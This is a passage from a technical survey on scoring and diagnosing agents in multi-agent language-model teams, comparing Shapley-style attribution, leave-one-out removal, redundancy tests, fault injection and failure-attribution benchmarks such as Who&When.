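The ordinary Shapley value includes joining orders that make little sense for a pipeline, such as both checkers joining before any agent that can write a draft. Several variants account for the team's structure.

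The Owen value averages an agent's contribution over the orders in which groups of agents can join and the orders within each group. In the running example, suppose the two checkers form one group and R and W are each a group of their own. C1 completes the team if the checkers join last (probability 1/3) and C1 is the first of the two (probability 1/2), so its Owen value is 1/6. R and W get 1/3 each. The checking stage as a whole also gets 1/3, however many checkers it contains.

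The Myerson value accounts for which agents can communicate with each other. If a coalition splits into parts that cannot communicate, its value is the sum of what the parts achieve separately. Two workers who can talk only through an orchestrator therefore get no credit for cooperating when the orchestrator is absent. In the running example, the Myerson and Shapley values are the same, because removing W disconnects the others, and no coalition succeeds without W anyway.

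*HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DAG-Shapley, a Shapley calculation that needs fewer runs. It applies to pipelines that never loop back, which can be drawn as directed acyclic graphs (DAGs). The paper's system uses seven agents to trade shares. Three analysts read the news, prices and company accounts. Three more agents turn the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader makes the decision. DAG-Shapley treats a coalition as able to run only if it contains a path from an analyst to the trader. It gives every other coalition a value of zero without running it, which leaves 49 of the 128 possible coalitions to run.

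Xia and colleagues also reuse outputs. The news analyst's work doesn't depend on which agents come later, so it needs to run only once, and each outlook agent runs once for every combination of analysts. This reduces model calls from 448 to 73. The reuse assumes that an agent always gives the same output for the same input, which the evidence on noise contradicts. If the news analyst writes one poor summary, that summary goes into every coalition that includes the analyst. The scores then reflect that particular set of outputs and may not show how the agents usually perform.

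HiveMind rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest score. Over two three-month periods, the system earned higher returns with these rewrites than without them on all four technology stocks in the test. But Xia and colleagues did not compare this with rewriting the prompt of a randomly chosen agent, so the returns do not show that the Shapley value was a good way to choose the agent.

### Doing the task or keeping the system running

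Lu and colleagues object to assigning a value of zero to coalitions that cannot run, because this mixes an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system able to run. Their measurements show how large the effect of that role can be. They report the effect of each change to an agent, so a negative number means the change did harm. In every team with an orchestrator, removing it had a worse effect than removing any other agent, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34. Replacing only its model, so that an orchestrator still assigned the work, had an effect between −0.04 and +0.03.

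The programming team had a similar bottleneck. Only its Coder had permission to write the solution, so a coalition without the Coder could not solve anything, and removing the Coder had a Shapley value as low as −0.64. Giving the Coder an improved prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03. The Coder's skill mattered, since replacing its model lowered success in all four layouts. But the removal score also reflects that no other agent could write to the file.

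In HiveMind, giving zero to coalitions that cannot trade can make the most necessary agent look like the worst one. A coalition's value is its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above that of a risk-free investment divided by how much the return fluctuates. This ratio is negative when the coalition loses money. Suppose that in a falling market every coalition that can trade has a negative ratio. A coalition without the trader makes no trades and gets zero, which is higher. Adding the trader therefore lowers the value of every coalition it enables to trade, and HiveMind may rewrite the trader's prompt even if the analysts were at fault.

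The objection matters to a developer who wants to know which agent to improve, because a score of zero is misleading for that purpose. Zero is still the right score for an operator who wants to know how much an outage of the orchestrator would affect the outcome.

Li and colleagues deal with broken coalitions by never running them. They average only over orders in which everything a part depends on has joined before it. This is not a neutral correction either. In the running example, W needs R's sources and the checkers need W's draft, so the only orders left are R, W, C1, C2 and R, W, C2, C1. The value always rises when the first checker joins. R and W, without whom there would be no report, get nothing:

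| Agent | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Owen, checkers grouped | Only orders that can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 5/12 | 1/3 | 0 |
| W | 1 | 5/12 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C1 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| C2 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

All four columns describe the same team and use the same v(S).

### How often the formulas disagree in practice

Real teams may be less sensitive to the choice of formula than the running example, which is small and extreme. Lu and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks: PlanCraft, WorkBench, BrowseComp-Plus (research questions over a fixed collection of documents) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems). Teams of four or five GPT-5.4 agents worked in the four layouts compared earlier, two of which add an orchestrator. Because the teams were small, the researchers could run every coalition and compute the Shapley values without sampling.

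The average rank correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley scores was 0.82 for removing agents and 0.66 for swapping their models. The averages for simulating removal and improving prompts fell in between. For comparison, two rankings of five agents that differ only in the order of two adjacent agents have a correlation of 0.9. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because when Lu and colleagues repeated the removal runs on PlanCraft, the two sets of coalition values correlated at only 0.76 to 0.86.

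Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than Shapley values. For removal alone, the reduction was at most 3.3-fold, less than the number of configurations would suggest. This is probably because the small coalitions that leave-one-out skips use the fewest tokens. One full set of removal runs on BrowseComp-Plus, across the four layouts, cost about $1,860 for leave-one-out and $4,160 for Shapley values.

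Leave-one-out and the Shapley value agree partly because some teams have an essential agent. If nothing works without the orchestrator, both formulas will usually rank it first. The orchestrator also affects the other agents' scores. A worker adds nothing to a coalition that lacks the orchestrator, so its Shapley value depends only on the orders in which the orchestrator joins before it, and in those orders the worker tends to join late. In a team of five, the comparison that leave-one-out uses, with everyone else present, accounts for 40% of the remaining weight. It would account for 25% if the orchestrator were always present and only the other four joined in random order. When Lu and colleagues recomputed the Shapley values this second way, the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

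Leave-one-out is therefore a better substitute for the Shapley value in a team with an obvious bottleneck than in a team of equals. On WorkBench, where two agents had the same role, the correlation for removal was as low as 0.10.

The close agreement among Shapley, Owen and Myerson values is less informative than it seems, because the three are often identical by construction. Lu and colleagues treated every agent as connected to every other in three of the four layouts, which makes the Myerson value equal to the Shapley value there. Their Owen value differs from the Shapley value only in teams with an orchestrator.

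Leave-one-out and the Shapley value worked about equally well for choosing which agents to change. Lu and colleagues removed, replaced or improved agents one after another in the order each ranking suggested, and averaged the success rates along the way. Leave-one-out rankings did worse than Shapley rankings by only 0.004 on average, compared with a typical success rate of 0.38. The kind of change and the layout of the team mattered far more than the choice of formula.

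Even so, the two scores can lead to different decisions. Judged by Shapley value, removing an agent did harm in 91% of cases, and where it helped, the gain was at most 0.017. But when Lu and colleagues removed the agent whose leave-one-out score most favoured removal, success on new tasks held steady or improved in 12 of 16 settings. On WorkBench, success rose by 3.5 points on average and token use fell by 26.5%. Many agents are useful in small teams that nobody intends to run, and the Shapley value counts that usefulness.

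### A medical team scored on accuracy and ethics

In the medical team MDTeamGPT, leave-one-out scores for accuracy and for ethics ranked the agents in nearly opposite orders. The team has a primary-care doctor who assigns the case to specialists, a lead physician who summarises their discussion, and two reviewers. One reviewer stores the doctors' reasoning for later use, and the other screens the final advice for safety and ethics. Lu and colleagues computed the scores by replacing the agents' model, GPT-5-mini, with Qwen 3.5 27B in one role at a time. They measured accuracy on 100 medical exam questions and ethical reasoning on 200 other questions.

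Because the scores are linear, adding the two outcomes together also adds each agent's two scores. An agent that helps one outcome and harms the other, like the Specialist, can therefore end up with a combined score near zero.

The reversal between the two rankings may be partly chance. Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.010, which is one question in a hundred. If the team answers 85% of the questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is between 3 and 4 percentage points, so differences of one or two questions can't rank agents reliably. The effects on ethics were larger. For example, replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by 0.08. These results are better evidence that accuracy and ethics need separate scores than that agents who improve one harm the other.

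### Shapley values for the parts of one agent

The same arithmetic works inside a single agent. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four modules: planning, reasoning, action, and reflection on what went wrong. Each module ran on either a small default model, Llama 3 8B, or the model under test, which makes 16 combinations. A later version, *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (2026), describes the players as upgrades, so a module's Shapley value is what the system gains when that module gets a better model.

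With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the test model, success on maths problems rose from 18.0% to 83.4%. The Shapley values were 0.038 for planning, 0.131 for reasoning, 0.442 for action and 0.042 for reflection. Apart from rounding, they add up to the gain of 65.4 points, as efficiency requires. On command-line tasks, reasoning had by far the largest share, 0.458 of the total 0.598.

Yang and colleagues then built mixed agents by choosing, for each module, the model with the highest Shapley value. The mixed agent beat the best single model on four of the seven kinds of task, including shopping (43.3% against 37.5%). It matched Claude alone on two, and did worse than Qwen 2.5 32B alone on maths (83.8% against 86.6%). These results are less consistent than they should be if Shapley values were a reliable guide to choosing modules, as Yang and colleagues describe them. One likely reason is that the values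 came from combinations of one test model with Llama, so they don't measure how modules from two strong models work together.

Reflection's scores were mostly close to zero, ranging from −0.040 to 0.069 across nine models and seven kinds of task. Yang and colleagues suggest that some tasks gave too little feedback to reflect on. But the score would also be near zero if reflection helped a lot and Llama, the stand-in, did it about as well as the test model. When they replaced Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the stand-in, 92% of pairs of test models kept the same order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, compared with 50% expected by chance.

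### What a near-zero score means for a QA agent

*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes MetaGPT, a team of agents organised like a software company. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect designs the system, a project manager makes a task list and an engineer writes the code. A quality assurance (QA) engineer then writes tests, runs the code and debugs it, for up to five rounds.

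*Agent That Matters*, whose title is almost the same as that of Lu and colleagues' paper, scored these agents on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. It found that the product manager was a dominant "veto player", an agent without which no coalition succeeds, like R and W in the running example. The QA engineer's effect was negligible or negative. Leave-one-out again tracked the Shapley and Banzhaf values well, as expected in a team with a veto player.

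The product manager's score is open to the objection about executability. HumanEval problems already specify precisely what the code should do, so a requirements document probably adds little. The product manager may be indispensable mainly because the next agent in the chain waits for its output.

Given the QA engineer's score, a developer could probably leave it out on problems like these, with the same other agents, and save the tokens it uses without a noticeable drop in the share of problems solved. If the score is reliably negative, the QA engineer breaks more working programs than it repairs.

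A score near zero doesn't mean the QA engineer is bad at finding bugs. Suppose the engineer's code is right 95% of the time, and the QA engineer repairs three in five of the failures, raising success to 98%. On HumanEval's 164 problems, this 3-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so a single comparison could come out near zero by chance. If the QA engineer also breaks three working programs in every hundred problems, its true score is zero, even though it repairs most of the bugs it meets.

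Testing can still be useful. *MetaGPT* (2023), the paper that introduced the system, found that running the code and using the results to correct it solved 4.2% more problems on HumanEval and 5.4% more on MBPP. The QA engineer could still add little if the engineer already runs and repairs its own code. The paper also found that on larger software projects, adding other roles to the engineer made the programs run more reliably and need fewer human corrections. A pass rate on short problems does not measure either of those benefits.

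We also can't tell from a near-zero score whether the QA engineer works. If nearly every program it receives is correct, a QA engineer that catches every bug will score almost the same as one that approves everything.

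## Overlapping agents and removal in groups

An agent can also score near zero because a second agent does the same job. In the running example, each checker scores zero under leave-one-out because the other still finds the error, but a developer who then drops both checkers will send out an error in every report. Each score is correct as long as the other checker stays, so neither measures the effect of removing both.

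Jiang and colleagues give an extreme case in which three agents all write the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of 14/3. In a partial case from their medical experiments, agents A, B and C had Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0, and leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0. If C adds nothing to any coalition, these figures are possible only if A alone would have scored 6 points and B alone 14, which makes A redundant because B already covered everything that A contributed. Jiang and colleagues, however, present this case as evidence that leave-one-out underestimates agents even without redundancy.

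Overlap can also hide harm. *MeClear* (2026), a paper on agents' stored memories, proves this for a group of r memories, any one of which is enough to cause a loss of Δ. Deleting just one doesn't change the loss, so each memory has a leave-one-out score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each one −Δ/r. The same would happen in a team where two researcher agents copy the same false claim from the same website. Removing either agent would leave the claim in the report, so both would get a leave-one-out score of zero.

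### What changes when C2 dies

Now suppose C2 has silently stopped working and approves every draft. A coalition then succeeds only if it contains R, W and C1. Removing any one of them makes the team fail, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1. Whichever of the three joins last completes the team, and each is equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. C2 scores 0 on both measures.

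| Agent | Leave-one-out, both checkers work | Leave-one-out, C2 dead | Shapley, both checkers work | Shapley, C2 dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| W | 1 | 1 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| C1 | 0 | 1 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| C2 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |

C2's leave-one-out score is zero whether C2 is a working spare or has failed. Its failure shows up in C1's score, which rises from 0 to 1. To find out whether a backup works, a developer has to remove the agent it backs up.

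The developer can notice the problem without a record of earlier scores, because two agents that can replace each other should have equal scores. If one scores 1 and the other 0, one of them can't do the other's job. The test needs drafts with errors, because on clean drafts removing C1 would do no harm even if C2 were not working.

C2's Shapley value also falls from 1/12 to 0 when C2 breaks, but this is a clumsy way to detect the failure. A working C2 makes a difference in only one in twelve joining orders. If a developer samples 20 random orders, there is an 18% chance that the sample includes none of these, which would make a working C2 look broken. Running the team without C1 tests directly whether C2 works.

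### Measuring the overlap between two agents

To measure how far two agents overlap, a developer can remove each one separately and then both together. The pairwise interaction of agents i and j is

I(i, j) = v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without both)

For the two healthy checkers, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The negative sign means that the agents are substitutes, because removing both loses more than the two separate losses combined. When C2 is dead, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. For R and W it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so they are complements. Removing either one already loses everything, so removing the other as well loses nothing more.

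*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that a single score per agent describes a team completely only if no agent's contribution depends on who else is present. It therefore gives each agent a separate contribution for every group of other agents it might join.

An interaction of zero is also ambiguous. Suppose the team had three healthy checkers. Removing any two would leave the third to catch the error, so every pair would have an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, the same as a pair with a dead member. The developer would see the overlap only by removing all three.

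The number of tests grows quickly with the size of the group. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples:

| Agents in the team | Single removals | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 |

For a team of ten agents and 100 tasks run three times each, it takes 16,800 runs to test the full team, the removal of each agent and the removal of each pair. Testing the removal of each triple as well brings the total to 52,800.

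Interactions are also noisier than single scores because they combine four measurements. If each success rate has a standard error of 4 points, the interaction has a standard error of 8 points, and halving that error takes four times as many runs. With 45 pairs and the usual 5% threshold, about two pairs would look significant even if no agents interacted.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026), which describes a team of agents for diagnosing rare diseases, gives an idea of how large a false effect can be. Its experiments removed agents that run only after another agent has ranked the possible diseases, so the removals could not affect the ranking. But each rerun sampled a new ranking, and the share of the 624 patients whose correct disease came first changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. The largest change would have suggested that the agent that writes up the results was making the diagnosis worse.

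Experiments would need many fewer runs if most interactions were small enough to ignore. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of a single agent, such as planning and tool use. A statistical model with one fixed effect per component explained 91.6% of the variation in scores. On a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, it did better than a model that included interactions between pairs. But some components that did harm on their own helped in particular combinations.

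A model can also fit well overall and still miss the most important overlap between agents. In the running example with both checkers working, the terms that involve both checkers account for only about 10% of the variance across the 16 coalitions. A model without those terms could explain the other 90% but would not show that one checker can replace the other.

Biologists ran into the same problem with genes and neurons. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and under good laboratory conditions geneticists can delete roughly four in five of them, one at a time, without killing the cell. Many of these genes still do important work, but another gene or pathway can take it over. Geneticists therefore also delete genes in pairs, and they call a pair synthetic lethal if the cell survives either deletion alone but not both together. They have built millions of these double mutants. When researchers used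 a laser to kill the main salt-sensing neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the worms were still weakly attracted to salt. The attraction disappeared only when they also killed three other types of neuron, whose contribution the main ones had masked.

### Two agents with the same role

For WorkBench, the benchmark of office tasks, Lu and colleagues used a team with a calendar coordinator, a project manager, an analyst and two generalists who handled customer records and email. The generalists overlapped because they had the same instructions and tools. In teams with an orchestrator, the orchestrator tried to keep them from duplicating each other's actions. In the other layouts, they were redundant.

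Adding the second generalist brought no further gain, so leave-one-out gave both a score near zero. The Shapley value also counted the smaller coalitions with only one of them. Depending on how the agents were changed, the rank correlation between the two formulas was 0.10 to 0.50, compared with averages of 0.66 to 0.82 across all four benchmarks.

The duplicate role probably isn't the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues report that leave-one-out gave near-zero scores to most of the agents, but the overlap accounts for only two of them. When most scores are close to zero, noise can easily reorder them, which also lowers a rank correlation. Measuring the interaction between the two generalists would separate these explanations. If they cover for each other, removing both should reduce performance much more than the two separate removals combined.

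### Backups that start only after a removal

The two checkers, like the two generalists, provide standing redundancy, meaning that both work in every run and appear in the trace. In other teams, the backup doesn't exist until something fails.

*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a self-healing team of this kind. A small program called a proxy handles each agent's messages, sets a time limit and has the agent's work reviewed against the requirements of its role. If the agent doesn't respond in time or keeps failing the review, a separate "meta-agent" starts a new agent in the same role with refined instructions. An ordinary trace contains no sign of this replacement, because the meta-agent creates it only after the original agent fails.

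Lee and colleagues tested this by terminating agents at random while teams built programs with graphical interfaces. Their self-healing team's accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 71.1%. MetaGPT, the simulated software company, has no such replacements, and its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 7.4%. With their recovery system added, MetaGPT reached 66.9% under the same conditions. If a developer ran removal tests on the self-healing team, hardly any agent would seem to matter.

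Removing agents in larger groups doesn't solve this, because the system can replace several agents at once. Even with 60% of agents terminated, the self-healing team's accuracy was 68.4%. To see what the original agents contribute, the developer has to switch off the recovery system as well.

The interaction formula works here too if one treats the faults and the loss of the recovery system as the two removals. Lee and colleagues report the necessary figures for web development, where the faults were a mixture of terminated agents, scrambled prompts and scrambled outputs:

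| | No faults | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of agents on | 59.7% | 49.8% |
| Replacement of agents off | 52.5% | 4.1% |

Faults alone cause a 10-point drop and switching off replacement alone causes a 7-point drop, but together they cause a 56-point drop. The interaction is about −38 points, the same sign as for the two healthy checkers.

A failed agent can also be replaced only if the failure is noticed. In the tests on graphical interfaces, the proxies identified every terminated agent, but only 84% of agents with scrambled prompts and 82% of agents with scrambled outputs. A checker that promptly approves every draft never exceeds a time limit, so only the review could catch it.

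The remaining agents often compensate only partly for a missing one. In Montazeri and colleagues' data-analysis system, the orchestrator fills in for a missing agent, but the full team's reports still beat those written without the analysis agent in 76% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model.

### Working back from a success

Engineers who run large websites had to choose groups of components to knock out long before there were teams of language models. Peter Alvaro and colleagues proposed a way to do it in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015). Their method starts from a run that succeeded and asks what could have prevented the success:

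1. Record the messages and computations that led to the good outcome (its lineage).
2. Write down, as a logical formula, every known way in which the system can reach that outcome.
3. Use a solver to find a group of failures that would block all of these ways at once.
4. Run the system with those failures. If it fails, the method has found a weakness. If it succeeds, the new trace contains a route that was missing from the formula, so add it and return to step 3.

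The process stops when it has found a weakness or has no group left to try. Suppose the trace in the running example shows that both checkers flagged the error. The known routes to success are then R, W and C1, or R, W and C2. The smallest groups whose removal blocks both routes are R alone, W alone, and the two checkers together (reliability engineers call such groups minimal cut sets). This leaves three removals to test out of a possible 15. If C2 is dead, only C1's flag appears in the trace, so removing C1 alone is one of the first experiments.

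Alvaro and colleagues built a prototype called Molly and ran it on 14 fault-tolerant systems. It found critical bugs in seven. For the other seven, *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* reports a guarantee that no combination of the faults considered could break the system within a limited number of steps. Molly often needed at most about a tenth as many runs as random testing, but it worked only on programs written in a special language that made the lineage easy to record.

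In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) adapted the method for Netflix, whose traces listed only the services that took part in answering a request and so didn't show redundancy. When they disabled the store that held a ready-made list of films, other services compiled the list from scratch, and the user saw no error. This fallback appeared in the trace only after the knockout. From then on, whenever the method disabled the store, it also disabled part of the fallback.

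In the running example, a trace of this coarser kind would list all four agents without showing that either checker is enough. To find this out, the method would have to remove C1, which reveals a route through C2, and then remove C2, which reveals a route through C1. It would remove both only after these two experiments. Including R and W, this takes five experiments, still a third of the 15.

The savings are much larger in a big system. For the request that starts the Netflix app, Alvaro and colleagues covered the possible failures in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which involved a combination of faults. They compare this with roughly 2^100 experiments for an exhaustive search. Nobody would attempt that search, so the comparison overstates the practical savings, but testing just the pairs among 100 possible points of failure would still take 4,950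 experiments.

The method is harder to apply to language-model agents because one run may succeed and the next fail under the same conditions. Netflix, which had a milder version of this problem, tried each combination of faults on several requests and counted it as a bug only if more than 75% of the requests failed. If a team of agents normally fails 40% of its tasks, its failure rate after a removal would need to be compared with that usual rate instead of a fixed threshold.

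Agent teams also fail in different ways from web services. Alvaro and Tymon suggest in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that injecting only delays between components would expose most bugs in how web services handle faults. Delays would miss many failures in agent teams, where a message can arrive on time but be wrong. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes AgentChaos, a tool that injects such faults by altering the responses of the models behind the agents.

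### Reading overlap from a single trace

Jiang and colleagues' Semantic Cooperative Games, the method that computes a Shapley-style score from one trace, tries to work out from the text whose work the result relied on, which a list of the agents that took part doesn't show. It applies to tasks with a marking scheme, such as medical answers that earn points for particular statements. For each statement that earned points, a language model identifies which earlier statements it came from and which agent wrote each one. This gives the smallest sets of agents that would have been sufficient for that statement.

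In one example, agents A and B together support a diagnosis, and agent C supports it alone. Removing C would leave the diagnosis in place, but the method shows the overlap without removing any agent. It also discards agents whose contributions weren't needed. If B alone is enough, a longer route through A and B adds no credit for A.

The running example shows how scores follow from such sets. The sufficient sets are R, W, C1 and R, W, C2. Write each agent's name for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The outcome is then

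v = R·W·C1 + R·W·C2 − R·W·C1·C2

The last term prevents double counting when both checkers are present. The agents in each term share its coefficient equally, so C1 gets 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, which is its Shapley value.

Jiang and colleagues compared the method with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions answered by three agents. Its rank correlation with the exact values was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.48 for a language model that simply judged each agent's contribution. Going from three agents to four increased the reduction in model calls from 85.7% to 93.3%, but the method's correlation fell to 0.67.

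These were favourable conditions. The three agents worked independently on separate parts of each question, so the setup met the theory's requirements by design. Jiang and colleagues also excluded items on which the judging model gave inconsistent verdicts. For 22% of the items they examined, three repeated judgements of the same answer differed for at least one group of agents.

Jiang and colleagues checked 160 of the language model's judgements that one statement supported another. For each, they removed the supposed support and had the agent write its message again. They confirmed 149 of the judgements. The supposedly supported statement appeared in 96% of the new messages when they reworded the context but kept the support, and in 2% when they removed the support.

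This is good evidence that most of the links are real, but it doesn't test whether the model found all of them, and missed links can hide overlap between agents. In one case, two agents both recognised that a patient's ulcers suggested leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, so either agent was sufficient. The marking scheme asked for a statement that the ulcers "may indicate" the disease, and the model rejected the second agent's answer because it was too definite. The method then gave all the credit to the first agent, as if it had no backup.

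Results also vary with the model that analyzes the trace. When Jiang and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with four other models, the rankings of agents stayed similar, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. But the links found by one replacement overlapped with Gemini's by under 6%. When they compared only which agents the links belonged to, the overlap was at least 61% for every replacement. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because one model may split a piece of reasoning into two steps while another keeps it as one.

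They also describe a direct test of redundancy, in which every agent has an identical clone. Leave-one-out's correlation with the exact values fell to zero, as expected. But the figures for their own method match those from the original test to every digit. These figures probably come from the original test and, if so, are not evidence of how well the method handles clones.

A single trace is therefore better for suggesting which agents to remove together than for deciding whether they can replace each other. It doesn't show backups that start only after a failure. It can also make a broken checker look useful. If C2 approves every draft, a model might count its approval of the corrected report as support for the result and list C2 as a working alternative to C1. Running the team without C1 would expose the mistake.

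## Finding the agent and step that broke one run

A developer with one failed run needs to know where it went wrong, and average scores over many tasks don't show that. Removing the suspected agent to test whether it caused the failure rarely makes the run succeed. The agent that made the mistake was usually also doing work the team needed, so without it the run fails for a different reason.

### Deleting, correcting and resampling

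This example uses the team of researcher R, writer W and checkers C1 and C2, with two changes: C2 now approves every draft, and C1 misses one error in ten. C1 reads each draft before C2. Yesterday W wrote an error into the draft, as it always does. C1 missed it, C2 approved the draft, and the report went out with the error.

The developer can delete an agent and run the whole team again. Alternatively, the developer can go back to one agent's message in the recorded run, change it, and let the later agents respond to the change. The new message can be a corrected version or a fresh attempt by the same agent (resampling). The chance of a correct report is then:

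| Agent | Deleted, whole team rerun | Message corrected | Message resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0% | no mistake to correct | 90% |
| W | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| C1 | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| C2 | 90% | 100% | 0% |

Deleting R or W leaves no usable report, and deleting C1 leaves only the dead checker. Rerunning the unchanged team would rescue the run nine times in ten, because C1 gets a second chance to notice the error. Deleting C2 would work equally often, for the same reason.

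Any one of three corrections makes the run succeed, so a developer who wants to name one faulty step needs a rule for choosing among them. Resampling doesn't help at C2, because C2 would approve the draft again. Resampling can only reveal a mistake that the agent sometimes avoids.

Deletion still makes sense when an agent did nothing but harm, such as a reviewer who overturned a correct answer.

### The decisive error

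One such rule is to find what Zhang and colleagues call the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction turns the failure into a success. In the example, that step is W's draft.

The failure logs that Zhang and colleagues' experts labelled form a benchmark called Who&When. The best results in the original 2025 study were 53.5% accuracy for naming the right agent and 14.2% for the right step. The agent is much easier to guess because a team has few agents, while a run can have many steps. The 126 logs from automatically assembled teams average 8.7 steps, so a random guess would find the right step at least 11% of the time. The 58 logs from hand-built systems average 51.6 steps.

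Some of the labels are doubtful. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents had failed together. For example, an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, *DoVer* found no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so a low score on this benchmark partly reflects the labels.

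A failed run may also have no step that made failure unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied a single customer-service agent whose success depends on the final state of a database. They looked for the earliest action after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Of 596 failed runs, 66 (11%) had such an action. In the others, the agent stopped or transferred the customer to a human while the goal was still achievable.

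For runs where the agent gave up, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point at which it did so, which is nearly always at the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. The same rule did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they had confirmed by replay. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best fixed-position rule. The methods they tested did not beat that rule on runs where the agent gave up, but several published systems clearly beat it on other data.

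### Better diagnoses from a trace

Several changes have raised accuracy since 2025, the simplest being a more complete record of each run. Chen and colleagues collected full traces of 220 failures in three systems to form a benchmark called TraceElephant. With these traces, a language model that could search the files named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 54% for agents and 17% for steps.

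The prompt also affects accuracy. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in each log and included in the prompt the instructions that the human labellers had followed. On the hand-built systems in Who&When, these changes raised GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 6% to 24%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, have the model work out how the steps depend on each other before it names one. The method has three stages:

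1. The model lists every suspicious step, including small slips that later agents could have fixed.
2. It draws an arrow from one step to a later one if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about. It then proposes a decisive error.
3. It searches along the arrows in both directions from that error, estimating how much each correction would improve the final answer.

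DCFA found the labelled step in 44.8% of the automatically assembled cases and 20.7% of the hand-built ones, averaged over six models. The strongest earlier method scored 32.3% and 16.7% with the same models. The third stage accounted for only 1.9 of the 12.5 points gained on the automatically assembled cases, but 3.5 of the 4.0 gained on the hand-built ones, whose logs are much longer. It also raised the time per case from about 32 seconds to 300. DCFA's best result on the hand-built systems was 24.1%, with GPT-5. Ma and colleagues did at least as well with GPT-4o by improving the prompt.

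DCFA has a model generate the corrected steps, attach the original later steps to them and predict the result, without running the corrections. But the agents wrote those later steps in response to the uncorrected messages, so the combined trace may be one the team could never have produced.

In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), each agent reviews its own part in the run and the other agents' behaviour, then votes privately on which component failed. In the full procedure, the agents also read each other's reviews and question one another before voting. On 121 Who&When cases, the full procedure named the right agent 57.9% of the time with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared with 30.6% for a single judge using the same model.

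This comparison makes the vote look better than it is. The teams had two to four agents, so picking one at random would be right about 36% of the time, more often than the judge. The judge could also name several components or none, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly. The vote count always returned one component, the correct number for these cases. The 57.9% is only a little above the 53.5% in Zhang and colleagues' original study, although the voters were not given the correct answer to the task, which many methods use.

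POIROT's more useful result is that conferring can make agents worse at finding the fault. In a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, agents who voted after private self-review identified the planted fault in about 85% of sessions with DeepSeek. When they read each other's reviews first, accuracy fell to about 36%. Most reviews mentioned a harmless oddity in the sessions, a data feed with financial results from the future. After reading them, many agents added the analyst who used that feed to their list of suspects. Letting the agents question one another raised accuracy only to 67%. On the Who&When cases, which are much shorter, neither the reviews nor the discussion made a significant difference.

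Another approach is to train a model specifically for diagnosis, which requires many failures with reliable labels. *AgenTracer* (2026) produces them by replaying failed runs with corrected actions to see which correction changes the outcome, and by planting errors in other runs. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on this data beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. *Who&When Pro* (2026) uses planted errors to build a larger test. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects one error and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failures in which the location of the error is certain, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

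### Trying the repair

Diagnosing a failed run from its trace means predicting that a certain correction would have saved it. A developer can test that prediction by restarting the run from the step where the correction applies. When Chen and colleagues let their diagnosing model do this, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more cases out of 220.

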